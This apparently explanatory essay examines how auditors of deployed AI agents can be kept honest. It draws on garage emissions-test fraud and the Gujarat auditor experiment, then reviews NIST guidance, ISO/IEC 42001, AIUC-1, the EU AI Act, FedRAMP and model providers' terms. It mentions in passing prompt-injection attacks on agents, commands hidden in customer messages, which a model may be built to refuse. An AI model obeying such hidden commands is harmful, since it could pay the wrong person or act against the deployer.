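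The best evidence that garages were cheating comes from a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes just before the test, but this leaves some of the car's self-checks unfinished. Cars built before 2001 could pass with two unfinished checks and newer cars with only one, so the trick worked better on older cars. Nearby rivals raised the pass rate for older cars but had almost no effect on the rate for newer ones. Making a test harder to fake can therefore greatly reduce the effect of an inspector's motives.

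New garages, which had yet to build up regular customers, responded to rivals much more strongly than established ones. Garages responded to rivals even though the state audited them. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended another 109.

One car in a hundred is a small effect, but it is the effect of adding only one rival. Earlier research from California, Mexico and New York, cited by Bennett and colleagues, estimated that between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail pass fraudulently. A company that tests AI agents is in much the same position as a garage if the deployer chooses the tester and can switch to another the next year.

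### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to get a yearly audit from an outside company, which the factory itself used to choose and pay. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in an experiment at 473 factories and published the results in 2013, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

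For about half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurements. Other engineers later repeated the readings at some of the factories without warning the auditors. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it the most.

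The experiment changed several things together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Paying auditors from a central fund might achieve little if nobody repeats their measurements, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee can save money by not visiting the factory. The threat of punishment also mattered, because Gujarat's regulator can close a factory or have its water and electricity cut off, which gave polluting factories reason to fear an honest report.

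A similar scheme for agents need not be expensive. If a thorough annual test costs $20,000 and a second team repeats one test in five, the average cost is $24,000 a year for each deployer, or 2.4 cents a ticket for a deployer that handles a million tickets a year. A flat fee would cost a deployer with 100,000 tickets ten times as much per ticket, but the fund could remove most of the burden on small companies by charging per ticket instead. Finding someone with the power to make deployers join is harder.

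### Who checks agents in late 2026

Few rules for AI agents in December 2026 resemble Gujarat's new system. Some are voluntary guidance, such as that from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Where there are outside auditors, the company they inspect usually pays them.

| Rule | Who checks | Who pays the checker | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidance | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
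| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification company | The company seeking the certificate | Time to correct faults, then no certificate |
| AIUC-1 | An approved auditor | The deployer | No certificate |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | The seller, then national authorities | The seller, then taxpayers | Fines, or removal from the market |
| US federal purchasing of cloud software | An outside assessor, then the government | Usually the seller, then taxpayers | No sales to federal agencies |
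| Model providers' terms | The provider | The provider | Loss of access to the model |

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, aims to produce voluntary guidelines and help industry write its own standards. Most of its output so far is preliminary. In November NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and defences against them, and is taking comments on it until 18 December. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, and notes that they may also suit deployers. Because all of this guidance is voluntary, a deployer in a price war can ignore it without breaking any rule.

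Guidance can still help, because a court might use it to decide what a careful company would have done, and a buyer can copy it into a contract. NIST is also working on how to identify agents, which is the subject of *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). If people could trace a fraudulent email to the agent that sent it, reputation would begin to protect strangers. If tracing raised the monthly chance of exposure from 0.1% to 1%, the premium needed to keep the filter would fall from 20 cents to 2 cents.

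ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how a company manages AI. It requires the company to assess the risks of its systems, make named people responsible for them and review its own work. A certification company audits this every year. But the standard sets no maximum error rate and no test that an agent must pass, so a deployer with good procedures can earn the certificate even if its agent is mediocre. The certificate is therefore weak evidence of an agent's quality for a retailer comparing refund agents.

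AIUC-1 is closer to what such a retailer needs, because it covers agents specifically and includes technical tests of how well they withstand attacks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. The link to insurance could make the certificate more reliable, because an insurer loses money if a certified agent fails. But the start-up also needs customers for its certificates, which could tempt it to certify agents too easily.

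A larger auditor has more to lose by passing a careless agent. Suppose an auditor that fails a deployer loses that client, while one that gets caught passing a careless agent loses its accreditation and every client. If all clients are equally profitable, an auditor with 100 clients gains by passing a careless agent only if its chance of getting caught is below 1%, while an auditor with ten gains if the chance is below 10%. A market with many small auditors eager for business may therefore produce more lenient certificates, as happened with garages. For a weakness that no attacker has yet found, the chance of getting caught may be below even 1%, in which case the larger auditor could also gain by passing the agent.

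### The EU AI Act

European law has much stronger penalties, but its strictest rules don't apply yet and probably won't cover the refund agent when they do. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications and scoring people for loans, but doesn't include handling refunds among them.

The rules for these uses were due to apply in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for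 high-risk systems, on quality management. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law, but following ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't create that presumption.

Some duties did begin on time. The law firm Steptoe notes that the transparency rules generally apply from 2 August 2026. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks must therefore tell customers when they are using a chatbot. A refund agent must likewise disclose that it is an AI. This disclosure costs next to nothing and does little to stop the agent from paying the wrong person.

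The Act will require the company that sells a high-risk agent to manage risks, test the agent and design it so that people can oversee it. The business using the agent will have to follow the seller's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it becomes dangerous.

Sellers of most high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. This avoids the risk that a seller's payments will corrupt an outside auditor, but it also means no auditor will catch the seller's mistakes. That leaves oversight to national authorities, which can demand documents, order a company to withdraw its product and impose fines.

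The fines may not worry a small company much. The maximum for breaking most of these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and small firms face whichever is lower. A start-up that earns €1 million a year from a hiring agent would owe at most €30,000, but it would save €100,000 by dropping checks that cost 10 cents on each of a million tasks. Having to withdraw the agent from the market is a greater threat. If the start-up earns a premium of 40 cents a task, withdrawal would cost it €400,000 a year, though a price war would shrink the premium and therefore the loss.

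The Act meets one condition necessary for a floor to prevent undercutting. As Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, it applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, so a deployer can't escape it by moving abroad.

The Act's timing also avoids the trap that Laufer and colleagues describe. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, more than two years before those for high-risk uses. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a floor of 0.6 on the provider alone raises final safety from 1.0 to 1.1, because the deployer still adds 0.5. The comparison is loose, because the Act mainly requires documentation and a copyright policy for most models, and its safety duties apply only to the most powerful ones. The Commission also hasn't yet requested technical standards for models, and instead points companies to a voluntary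 code of practice.

### Buyers who set their own rules

A large customer can impose a standard without waiting for a law. The US government's FedRAMP programme requires cloud software to pass a security assessment before federal agencies use it. The seller usually hires the assessor, as factories did in Gujarat, but government staff review the evidence and can withdraw approval later, which is a serious penalty because the seller loses such a large customer. Pillsbury, another law firm, reads NIST's recent work as a sign of growing federal interest in security controls for agents. If purchasing officers write NIST's voluntary guidance into their contracts, any deployer that wants those contracts will have to follow it.

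Private companies commonly ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, which the supplier pays an accounting firm to produce and which describes and tests the supplier's security controls. A retailer could hire its own tester instead, but whether this makes sense depends on its size. A $20,000 test equals a fifth of what a retailer with 100,000 tickets a year spends annually on its refund agent, but only 0.2% for a retailer with ten million.

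Retailers will insist on a fraud check, which saves them money, more readily than on a filter that protects third parties. Government agencies are more likely to care about third parties, and a deployer that has built the filter for an agency might keep it for all its customers.

### Model providers as regulators

Model providers can reach deployers that no regulator or large buyer will ever examine, because every deployer that rents a model has to accept the provider's terms. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires chatbots and agents that deal with the public to disclose that they are AI, and it requires a qualified person to review the output in certain consumer uses, such as legal and medical advice. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. A refund agent would have to identify itself as an AI, but such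 terms don't require its deployer to test it on fraudulent tickets.

The provider pays for its own checks, so no auditor depends on the deployer's goodwill. However, the provider itself depends on the deployer for revenue. At the 15 cents per ticket in the earlier example, it earns $150,000 a year from a deployer with a million tickets, and it loses this if it cuts the deployer off. A deployer with 10,000 tickets brings in only $1,500, which would pay for less than two days of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. The provider therefore has little reason to antagonise its large customers and can't afford to inspect its small ones by hand.

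A model provider can scan the text that passes through its model for signs of abuse, unless it has agreed not to keep that data. But it can't see whether a retailer's clerk reads refund requests before approving them, or whether the retailer's system has a spending limit.

A deployer that loses access can often move within days to another provider, or to an open-weight model, whose maker cannot cut off access. Banks face a similar problem with dishonest shops, and card companies deal with it by keeping a shared list of merchants that banks have cut off. Model providers could keep a similar list of deployers, though competition authorities might object if rivals agreed on whom to refuse. The authorities would have particular reason to look closely because providers now sell agents themselves and could use strict rules for deployers to hold back competitors.

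Safeguards that a provider builds into the model avoid most of these problems. If the model refuses to follow commands hidden in a customer's message, the provider doesn't have to inspect anyone, and a deployer in a price war can't save money by leaving the protection out. Providers can also limit who gets their most capable models, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Neither measure covers the local mistakes that only a deployer can prevent, such as crediting the wrong account when two are similar.
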